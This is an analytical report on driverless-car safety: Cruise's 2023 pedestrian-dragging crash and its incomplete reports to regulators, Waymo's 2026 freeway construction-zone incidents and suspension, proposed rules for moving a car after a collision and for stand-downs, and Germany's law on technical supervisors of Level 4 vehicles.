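On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). Engineers have good reason to make a car pull over by itself, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard.

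Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Neither firm reviewed Cruise's safety practices in general. Cruise filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre on law and technology, notes that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted.

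### Two impacts and a restart

At about 9:29 p.m. the empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
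| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph; the robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The ADS starts to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph; the ADS registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
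| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| 5.8 | The ADS detects mismatched wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest with a rear wheel on her legs |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver in the robotaxi's place would probably have hit her too, because people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It also calculated that the ADS could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. That is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted two seconds earlier, when the Nissan hit her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) adds that the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. California law requires drivers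 approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed to protect them.

### How the software chose to move

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated the severity and chose a response based partly on which side of the car had been hit. It inferred the side from the object's tracked position just before impact. By then the woman was so close that the car's lidar, which senses objects with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car.

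A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder "outermost lane stop", in which the car looks for somewhere to stop away from moving traffic. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the ADS rejected the position and set off again.

The Cruise software's rules allowed the car to drive on after a side impact, even one with a person. When choosing a response to a collision, the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a person, so recognising the pedestrian more reliably would not have changed what the rules allowed. Koopman (2024) writes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the software "essentially forgot" it had hit a pedestrian, which describes the failure to track her but doesn't explain the restart.

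Engineers at Cruise had decided in advance to let the car pull over after a side impact without waiting for a person, so nobody at the company decided that evening that it should move. The car requested remote help but did not wait for a reply. The published version of Exponent's report omits Cruise's detailed justification for the rule. Koopman suggests that the company may have been responding to criticism that its stranded cars blocked streets.

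### What remote staff could have stopped

Within seconds of the impact, the car sent a three-second video to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. Staff connected to the car within five seconds, according to Koopman. Notes from an internal Cruise interview record that one worker saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either worker. Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, told colleagues the next morning that the car had moved before remote staff connected. Both accounts indicate that the car started moving before staff could have told it to stay.

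A worker who connected after five seconds and needed two more to understand the scene and send a stop command would have acted at about seven seconds, when the car was already slowing. A remote stop could have helped more if the wheel had not slipped, because the ADS might have continued for up to 100 feet, which takes about nine seconds at 7.7 mph.

Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car would probably have prevented the dragging. The case for a safety driver is stronger here than in the Uber crash in Tempe, because even a safety driver watching a television show would have felt the car run over a person.

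The remote staff could also have called an ambulance, but Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash, and the emergency crews who arrived used the car's voice link to ask remote staff to keep it still.

### When leaving the lane is safer

Pulling over is usually the right response to a breakdown, since a car that stays in its lane can block traffic or cause a rear-end collision. The same is true after a low-speed scrape between two cars, if everyone is accounted for.

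The rule assumes that nobody is under the car or caught on it. That is a safe assumption after an ordinary breakdown, but not after a collision with a person. The sensors may be unable to confirm that nobody is there, because their coverage is poor close to the car and beneath it. Exponent found that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. In San Francisco, moving the car also had no benefit, because it was already in the outermost lane.

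A waiting car blocks traffic, but it would rarely have to wait. The crash was the first in more than five million miles in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian. Waiting 20 minutes after each such injury would block traffic far less than ordinary breakdowns do. The total blockage would be somewhat greater, because a car would also have to wait after hitting things it could not identify, many of which would turn out to be debris.

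### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had hurried into the road between two queued cars. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when it braked. It hit her near its front right headlight and stopped in its lane almost immediately. In a statement that Blad quotes, Waymo estimates that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

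A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived.

Unlike in the San Francisco crash, the Waymo stayed where it had stopped until a person directed it elsewhere, and that person called the emergency services. The call shows better practice by Waymo's remote staff. The wait is weaker evidence of better software, because the NTSB has not explained whether the ADS was required to wait or would have moved on its own under other conditions. Cruise's software would also have made an emergency stop if it had correctly registered a frontal impact.

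The circumstances also differed. The girl in Santa Monica got up and walked away in daylight, so the agent could probably tell where she was fairly easily, whereas the woman in San Francisco was under the car at night. The Santa Monica collision therefore does not show whether Waymo's software or staff would notice a person trapped beneath one of its cars.

Moving the car before the police arrived cleared a lane beside a school during drop-off, but it altered the scene. Moving a car seems reasonable when the injured person is safely away from it and cameras have recorded where it stopped. NHTSA is examining Waymo's response after the impact as part of a separate evaluation, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

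### A specification for moving after a collision

A rule based on these two cases would apply to any contact that may have involved a person outside the car, including contact with an object that the software cannot identify. It could read as follows:

1. The car stops, holds its brakes and contacts a remote worker. It does not pull over by itself.
2. The worker calls the emergency services before considering any movement.
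3. Before the car moves, the worker must know where every person involved is now, and that nobody is under the car or caught on it. If the ADS has lost track of someone, their position is unknown.
4. The worker must also know that the car can still steer, brake and sense its surroundings, and that the new position is safer than the present one.
5. Only a remote worker trained to handle collisions may authorise the move. Once police, firefighters or paramedics are present, the worker also needs their consent.
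6. The authorisation covers one move to a specified place at walking pace. The car stops at once if it meets unexpected resistance.
7. If the connection fails, the car stays where it is with its hazard lights on until the connection returns or emergency crews release it.

The third requirement follows Koopman, who argues that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous. Meeting it depends on what the worker can see. In San Francisco, the woman's lower legs were visible to the left-side camera throughout, but the first two clips sent to Arizona showed only the collision. Workers need live views from every side. If they still cannot see under the car, they could ask a passenger or bystander to look.

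The wording of the question matters here, as it did with the school bus in Austin. A worker can answer "yes" to "Is the way clear?" without having found the injured person. If the question were "Where is the person?" and the worker had to answer by marking the spot on the image, a worker who could not find the person could not answer, and the car would stay put.

The limit on resistance would have shortened the dragging. The car began its final stop two seconds after the wheel spin and came to rest three seconds later. After a collision with a person, the ADS should treat a spinning wheel as a sign that someone may be trapped.

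After a collision, the ADS should not move the car just because a time limit for an answer has passed. Someone may be trapped under the car, and waiting does not free them. At a dark traffic signal, by contrast, a car that has waited long enough for an answer might reasonably cross with care.

### On a railway crossing or on fire

A car that hits someone and stops on a railway crossing may not have time to follow these rules. Suppose the warning lights start flashing 20 seconds before a train arrives, and the car must travel 10 m to clear the track. If a remote worker takes 5 seconds to connect and 10 to find the injured person, the car has 5 seconds left and must average 2 metres per second, which is faster than walking pace. If the connection failed, under the seventh rule the car would stay on the track as the train approached.

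The specification therefore needs an exception that engineers write in advance and regulators approve, so that a remote worker does not have to decide in five seconds whether to move the car. If a car on a crossing detects a train or active warning signals, it should clear the track without authorisation, avoiding anyone it can detect. Moving could severely injure a person trapped underneath, but a train would probably kill them and could also kill passengers in the car.

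The exception has to be narrow because a map error helped set the Cruise car moving. Before moving, the car should need live evidence of a train as well as a map label. Without that evidence, it should stay where it is while the passengers get out and the remote worker asks the railway to stop traffic.

Fire is usually a weaker reason to move. Passengers can escape if the car stops and unlocks its doors, and moving the car does not put the fire out. In a tunnel or beside a fuel pump, moving the car could protect many people, but a remote worker or firefighter should first confirm that nobody is under it.

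The hardest case is a person trapped under a burning car before firefighters arrive. A bystander may be able to see which way the car can roll without crushing the trapped person, and a remote worker could authorise a very short movement based on what the bystander reports. If the connection has failed, people at the scene need a physical way to release the brakes and push the car. That would also let a well-meaning bystander move the car when they shouldn't, so the release should have clear instructions to check underneath first.

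### What Cruise told the regulators

The ADS started the car moving again within a twentieth of a second, while Cruise's managers had hours to decide what to tell regulators and weeks to correct what they had said.

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October a Cruise director, Matthew Wood, told colleagues that the car had driven forward after stopping, apparently with the woman underneath. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company met officials that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The city's transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly and asked about it.

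According to Koopman, Cruise's staff considered the dragging their biggest issue and were relieved when regulators did not ask about it. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA left it out. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after senior staff knew this was untrue.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. In Cruise's favour, the company had sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting. But Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

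If a car moved again with someone underneath, the crash report needs to say so in writing, even when a video accompanies it. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer approve each report together with a regulatory lawyer, and that the company promptly amend reports when it learns more. It also found no sign that anyone at Cruise had spoken to the remote workers who dealt with the car until more than a week after the crash, although these workers were the first people to see what had happened.

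On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety staff raised the possibility of grounding the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and West decided that the data did not justify this, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". A good overall record does not make a known fault acceptable, particularly if engineers can disable the function responsible. Cruise could perhaps have kept the cars running but stopped them from pulling over after any contact with a person.

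The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise then paused all driving operations nationwide and, in November, recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees.

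The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million. In 2024 Cruise also agreed to pay $112,500 to settle the California Public Utilities Commission's case and $1.5 million to settle NHTSA's case over Cruise's incomplete reports. With the criminal fine, these penalties totaled about $2.1 million, far less than the woman's settlement. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

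## Deciding where and when a fleet may drive: Waymo's freeway service in 2026

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day. This was a stand-down, a decision to stop or restrict a service until someone resolves a hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving three times in seven months, and its cars drove into closed lanes again after each of the first two restrictions. Cruise's managers had rejected a stand-down in October 2023, although they knew their car had dragged a pedestrian.

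### From launch to recall

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's own chronology up to the summer. The dates for 5 and 6 November come from Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

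| Date in 2026 | Incident or decision |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee meets and restricts freeway driving until new operational measures are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
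| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway service |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo from California's freeways; Waymo suspends freeway rides elsewhere |
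| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls and announces them the next day |

The June recall covered every Waymo vehicle that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo said the problem arose because the ADS sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The new software was meant to correct both faults and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone.

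In May the committee restricted freeway driving one day after the incidents, but the autumn response was slower. Using the recall documents, Rivers counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came after both incidents the DMV later cited. Waymo has not explained when it learned of each incident, so it may have detected them late or decided to continue freeway driving. The DMV announced its restriction on 17 November, six days after imposing it.

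One of the November recalls concerns closed freeway lanes. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a software fix.

### When a person suspends the ordinary rules

A closed lane can look much like an open one, with the same asphalt and lane markings, and the gap between two cones may be wide enough for a car. Drivers have to infer from cones, signs and flashing lights that a road crew has closed the lane. An ADS that treats cones only as objects to avoid could drive between them into the closed lane.

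A traffic break is harder still. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* describes how California police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. No sign shows the temporary speed limit. Passing a slow vehicle is normally legal and sensible, but here the police are ordering drivers to stay behind it. On 6 November the Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to get past, until police blocked it. Auto.cz's *Autonomní taxíky Waymo nesmí na kalifornské dálnice. Stahují se ze všech* explains that the software treated the police car simply as an obstacle. That fits the car's behaviour, but Waymo has not published a technical account that confirms it.

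The car must also keep following an order after the person who gave it is out of sight. The second November recall followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would normally have assumed that the order to stop still applied. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November.

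Authorities can give companies some of these orders electronically. Sierra Daily News reports that rules California approved in April 2026 let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies have two minutes to redirect their fleets. That could work well for a building fire, but a traffic break moving at 30 mph travels a mile in two minutes, so the zone would have to move with it. For now, the car still has to recognize what the police car in front of it is doing and respond correctly.

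### Whether remote staff had a say

No published account establishes whether any of the cars that entered closed lanes requested guidance from a remote agent. Auto.cz reports that police said they had no contact with Waymo before or after the traffic-break incident. Remote staff therefore probably did not check with the officers, but they could still have advised the car.

Waymo's June remedy included "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that had entered a freeway construction zone, so staff may have had too few ways to help before then. The filing does not describe what they could do before or after the change.

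An agent has little time to prevent a car from entering a closed lane. At 65 mph, the car travels about 116 m in the four seconds an agent might take to answer, and unlike the car facing the school bus in Austin, it cannot safely stop in its lane to wait. A traffic break allows more time because traffic is already moving slowly. The ADS could stay behind the police car while an agent answered the question "Are the police holding traffic back?"

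For planned roadworks, people can decide much earlier, because staff can collect closure notices and mark the affected ramps on the cars' maps before the night shift starts. Waymo adopted operational measures like these after the Phoenix incidents. They depend on accurate notices, but a crew may close a different lane from the one planned.

### Setting the limits and accepting the risk that remains

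In California, a company's engineers and managers choose an operational design domain, and two agencies then have a say. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the DMV approved an expanded domain on 21 November 2025, after which Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

Some limits are easier to enforce than others. A map can keep every car off the freeway, but a rule against driving in closed lanes works only if the car or somebody monitoring it knows that a lane is closed. Flooding raises the same problem. In a separate recall, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA records this interim remedy as complete by 20 April 2026, but in May the company still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

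In a safety case, engineers present a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. A safety case for freeway driving might start with the claim that the service causes no more serious injuries than careful human drivers would. The engineers would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the car can brake in time at 65 mph, that it recognises closed lanes, and that it can stop safely if a sensor fails. They would support each claim with evidence from simulations, track tests and supervised driving.

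An incident can refute one of these claims. In May, cars drove between cones, which showed that the ADS did not reliably recognise closed lanes. The November incidents were more damaging because they also gave reason to doubt the tests from which Waymo had concluded that its correction worked.

Even a good safety case leaves what engineers call residual risk. Managers accept it when they release the service, and a regulator accepts it when it grants a permit. Passengers accept it too, but with little information. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo sped through a construction zone in May with police behind it, told CBS San Francisco that he and his fiancée thought they would die. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo gave him three free rides. Road workers never agreed to the risk, and they have the least protection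 if a car enters their lane.

### What Waymo's safety record measures

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. At the time of its school-bus recall in December 2025, the company claimed 80% fewer crashes causing injury, 91% fewer causing serious injury, and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. By September 2026, it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes.

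Waymo calculates such figures by dividing the number of crashes by the miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. It compares the result with a rate for human drivers, derived from police-reported crashes and traffic mileage in the same cities. Crashes count regardless of who caused them. The method is reasonable, and small errors in the data probably can't explain reductions this large. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* adds some outside support. The newspaper analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

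The comparison with human drivers has several weaknesses. A crash rate below the human average does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. No national rule requires companies to report their mileage, so outsiders depend on Waymo for the mileage they need to calculate its crash rate.

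Deaths are also too rare to provide much evidence yet about a fleet's safety. American traffic kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same true rate would have about a 5% chance of covering 250 million miles without a death, so a fleet would need about that many death-free miles before anyone could conclude with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Covering that distance takes more than a year at four million miles a week.

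The 2025 figures cover almost only city streets, because public freeway service had only just begun. This is their most important weakness for this decision, since they are not evidence that the cars are safe on freeways, let alone near road crews.

### How a safe fleet can fail badly in one place

A fleet can have a low average injury rate despite a serious failure in a rare setting. In this invented example, a fleet drives 100 million miles, including 10 million on freeways and 10,000 in closed lanes. The ADS has 50 times as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers in closed lanes, but 80% fewer everywhere else.

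| Setting | Miles | Injury crashes with human drivers | Injury crashes with the ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 90 million | 90 | 18 |
| Open freeway lanes | 10 million | 10 | 2 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 10,000 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Total | About 100 million | About 100 | 25 |

The fleet has 75% fewer injury crashes overall. A company could truthfully advertise that figure while its cars were extremely dangerous to road crews.

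But the closed-lane figure is also not enough to decide whether to stop freeway service. Across all freeway driving in this example, the ADS causes seven injury crashes and human drivers cause about ten, so a suspension that moved every passenger into a car with a human driver would lead to about three more. If people regard a crash into a road crew as twice as bad as an ordinary one, however, the weighted totals are 12 for the ADS and 10.2 for human drivers, which favors suspension.

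The type of road also matters. If passengers stayed with Waymo but the cars took city streets instead, the same 10 million miles would result in about two crashes. If the new routes were 50% longer, there would be three, still fewer than on the freeway with either kind of driver. But city streets have more pedestrians and junctions than freeways, so Waymo would need separate crash rates for each type of road to calculate this properly.

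Waymo has pointed out that none of the 11 recent closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. This is only weak reassurance, because even if each incident independently had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 11. The true risk is probably much lower, but 11 incidents are too few to show it.

### Whether to stop

Waymo's strongest reason to keep driving on freeways is that a stand-down would also lead to injuries. Some passengers would drive themselves or hire a human driver, and a few would be hurt in crashes that the ADS would have avoided, though nobody could identify which people those were. Every large fleet also has occasional unusual failures. If each failure stopped the service, companies might never operate long enough to realize the benefits of driving that is safer on average.

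The DMV still had good reasons to stop Waymo's driverless freeway operations. The November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had corrected the software. The agency called the operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working. The disruption was also limited, since Waymo continued to provide over half a million trips a week on surface streets and could keep testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

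On the public evidence, the restriction was justified. The hazard was specific, Waymo's correction had failed, and the company could keep most of its service running. The case for grounding the whole fleet because of closed freeway lanes would have been much weaker.

### The request to stop during school bus hours

In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo for a narrower stand-down, during school bus hours only. Waymo refused.

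BGR reports that at least five of the 19 school-bus violations on the district's list came after Waymo had assured the district of a software fix. In one of the 19, a student was still in the road. Waymo replied that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. If that was true, replacing Waymo trips with human-driven ones could have put more children at risk, but the district disputed the update's effectiveness.

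The district's proposal had a practical advantage, because a company can suspend service at set times without relying on the ADS to recognise a bus. But it would also have prevented many useful trips that never came near a bus. Waymo could have offered a compromise, such as keeping its cars off bus routes at pick-up times if the district supplied the routes.

If Waymo had agreed to suspend service until it could show that the problem was solved, its car would probably not have encountered the bus that the remote agent misjudged in January. The car was empty, so no passenger would have lost a ride at that moment.

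The two cases differ most in who could force a decision. The DMV controls Waymo's permits in California and could restrict them, while the school district could only document violations and ask Waymo to act.

### What a stand-down rule would specify

A company could decide in advance when it will suspend service, so that managers do not have to argue about it while the cars are still driving. Dangerous behaviour should trigger the rule, rather than injuries. One entry into an active work zone could require a review within 24 hours, and a second within 30 days could automatically suspend the service involved. If the same failure recurs after the company has declared it corrected, one incident should be enough to suspend service. Under this rule, Waymo would have suspended freeway service by 19 April, and again after the first closed-lane incident in October if that incident had the same cause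 as those in the June recall.

An automatic trigger will sometimes stop a service needlessly. For example, the car may have been right to pass a cone that had blown into an open lane. The reviewers could lift the suspension within hours if the video showed this. A larger fleet will have more of these needless suspensions, so the company might set a higher threshold for minor errors, but not for errors that endanger people on foot.

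A safety officer on duty should be able to impose the suspension at once, without asking the executives who answer for revenue. Only a separate safety board should be able to lift it, and the board should have to record its reasons and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. Waymo's two internal bodies roughly resemble this arrangement, and in May the committee acted quickly. A regulator still needs the power to intervene, because a company may judge its own corrections too leniently. The company should report each suspension the same day to the regulator and the affected road or school authorities.

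The suspension should cover the smallest area or set of conditions that the company can reliably enforce. A company cannot reliably keep its cars out of closed lanes if the cars cannot recognise them, but it can keep the cars off freeways. A fault in software that every car uses can affect cars in any state, so Waymo was right to suspend freeway rides outside California too.

Restarting freeway service should require evidence about the specific failure, not another month of good average figures. Waymo's first recall filing, which NHTSA dates to June 17, described the remedy only in general terms. Cars began returning to freeways eight days later. The amended filing lists the software changes but no test results, so the public could not judge how well Waymo had tested them.

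Engineers should first reproduce the old incidents and show that the new software handles them. They should then test it on closures they did not use to develop the fix, including some with missing cones or unfamiliar police manoeuvres. If the cars handle 300 varied closures without an error, engineers can be about 95% confident that the cars fail in fewer than 1% of similar ones. A fleet that meets 100 closures a day could still enter a closed lane about once a day, so 300 tests are not enough. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 closures without an error. Simulation could supply many of these tests if engineers check it against real roads.

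Waymo's specialists can help collect the rest, but engineers have to record a failure whenever a specialist takes the wheel to keep the car out of a closed lane. Otherwise the specialist's skill would make the software look better than it is. Once the cars meet the standard, the company could reopen a few freeways in daylight before allowing driving at night, when much of the roadwork takes place.

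The DMV has not published a numerical threshold. It wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and it will then decide whether they may return.

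## German law: a person who approves manoeuvres the car proposes

The Waymo car that faced a school bus in Austin requested help from a remote worker because the company's engineers had chosen to design it that way. In Germany, the law specifies when a driverless car must consult a person, who that person may be, and how the car must act on the answer.

### The act and the ordinance

In 2021, Germany added sections 1d to 1l to its Road Traffic Act (StVG) to cover vehicles that drive without a driver inside an approved area, which corresponds to Level 4. The government's bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), sets out the scheme. Parliament passed it on 20 May 2021 with some changes, including a new definition of the minimal risk condition, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des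 Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The bill is still a good guide to how the scheme works, but its wording sometimes differs from the act's. The act took effect on 28 July 2021, according to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021).

The practical detail is in an ordinance known as the AFGBV, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Genehmigung und zum Betrieb von Kraftfahrzeugen mit autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022). It has applied since 1 July 2022, and an act of May 2026 last amended it. Together the two texts divide the key decisions among several people and bodies:

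| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| May this type of vehicle operate without a driver? | Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) |
| On which roads? | The vehicle's keeper proposes an area; usually a state authority approves it |
| Is the vehicle fit to go out today? | The keeper's qualified staff, after a test drive and a daily check |
| May it make an exceptional manoeuvre? | The technical supervisor, or a helper; the vehicle can still refuse |
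| May it set off again from a minimal risk condition? | The technical supervisor, after finding out why it stopped |

The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle. The government did not expect private citizens to be keepers of such vehicles in the foreseeable future. The keeper's duties, which include a full inspection every 90 days, suit a fleet operator better than a family. In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry's association, Bitkom, asks for simpler approvals and fewer duplicate checks.

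A KBA test permit, which is easily confused with approval for regular service, requires somebody to monitor the vehicle constantly during a test. For an autonomous function, that person is a technical supervisor who is physically present. A company with a "Level 4 permit" may therefore still have a person present for every trip. In an early case of approval for regular use, the KBA cleared a driverless parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz in November 2022 for a garage at Stuttgart airport, a much simpler setting than a city street.

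### What the vehicle must do alone

The bill requires the vehicle to handle the whole driving task in its approved area without a driver intervening. It must obey the traffic rules by itself and have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

The vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition when:

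- it could continue only by breaking traffic law
- it reaches the limits of its system or its approved area
- a technical fault impairs the autonomous driving function
- the supervisor deactivates it
- it loses its secure radio link, or somebody gains unauthorised access to the link
- the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger someone

In the first of these cases, the vehicle must also propose manoeuvres that would let it continue, and must send the supervisor enough data to decide whether to approve one. The legal term for this approval is "release".

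The bill allows a second arrangement for other situations that the vehicle cannot manage. The vehicle signals in good time that it needs help, and the supervisor, rather than the vehicle, specifies a manoeuvre. The vehicle must check the instruction before carrying it out.

### The technical supervisor

The technical supervisor has to be a natural person, so a company cannot hold the post. The keeper must either do the job or appoint somebody qualified, and must provide the rooms and computer systems for it. The bill lists four duties:

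- to release the vehicle for an alternative manoeuvre that it has displayed, once its data allow the supervisor to assess the situation
- to deactivate the autonomous driving function at once when the vehicle signals that this is necessary
- to assess the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any measures needed for road safety
- to contact the occupants at once, and make the scene safe, whenever the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition

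The supervisor can also deactivate the vehicle at any time, and the vehicle must then bring itself to a safe stop.

A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence for the relevant class of vehicle. The authority also checks criminal and driving records, and more than three penalty points disqualify a candidate. Waymo, by comparison, asks its remote agents to have a clean driving record and take several aptitude tests.

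The engineer need not be the person who responds to the car's proposals. With the keeper's consent, a supervisor may use helpers who have at least three years of professional experience in transport or with motor vehicles. Helpers do not need a degree, but they need a driving licence if they approve manoeuvres or drive the vehicle. They train with the manufacturer at least once a year and take a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. The annual test is probably more useful for this work than an engineering degree, which helps in interpreting a fault signal but not much in judging whether a lorry is parked or waiting in a queue.

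### Who pays when an approval goes wrong

If an approved manoeuvre injures somebody, the victim can usually claim from the keeper without proving fault. German law normally exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h from this strict liability. The bill removed the exemption for vehicles driving autonomously, which matters because many driverless shuttles are slow. The keeper must also insure the technical supervisor against liability (Library of Congress, 2021).

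Schwartz (2025), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, examines liability under the Road Traffic Act alongside product liability and general tort law, under which the manufacturer may also be liable. The statute, as reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1*, still treats a person who switches on a Level 3 system as the driver while the system steers. A technical supervisor does not count as the driver and is in a better position, because someone who sues the supervisor personally would generally have to show fault.

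These rules make it less likely that one employee will bear the cost of a poor design. But insurance covers only damages, so a supervisor who carelessly approves a fatal manoeuvre could still be prosecuted, as the safety driver in Tempe was.

### Why nobody has to watch the car

The bill describes a vehicle that drives without a supervisor "permanently" monitoring the trip. The supervisor's duties to approve a manoeuvre and to deactivate the driving function arise when the vehicle sends a signal. Under the older sections of the act, a Level 3 driver has a broader duty. They must take over when the system prompts them, and also when it is obvious that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

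Leaving out constant monitoring makes sense because having one person monitor each vehicle would remove much of the economic point of driverless transport. The supervisor would also have to watch, over a delayed video link, a machine that hardly ever fails, which is a job people do badly.

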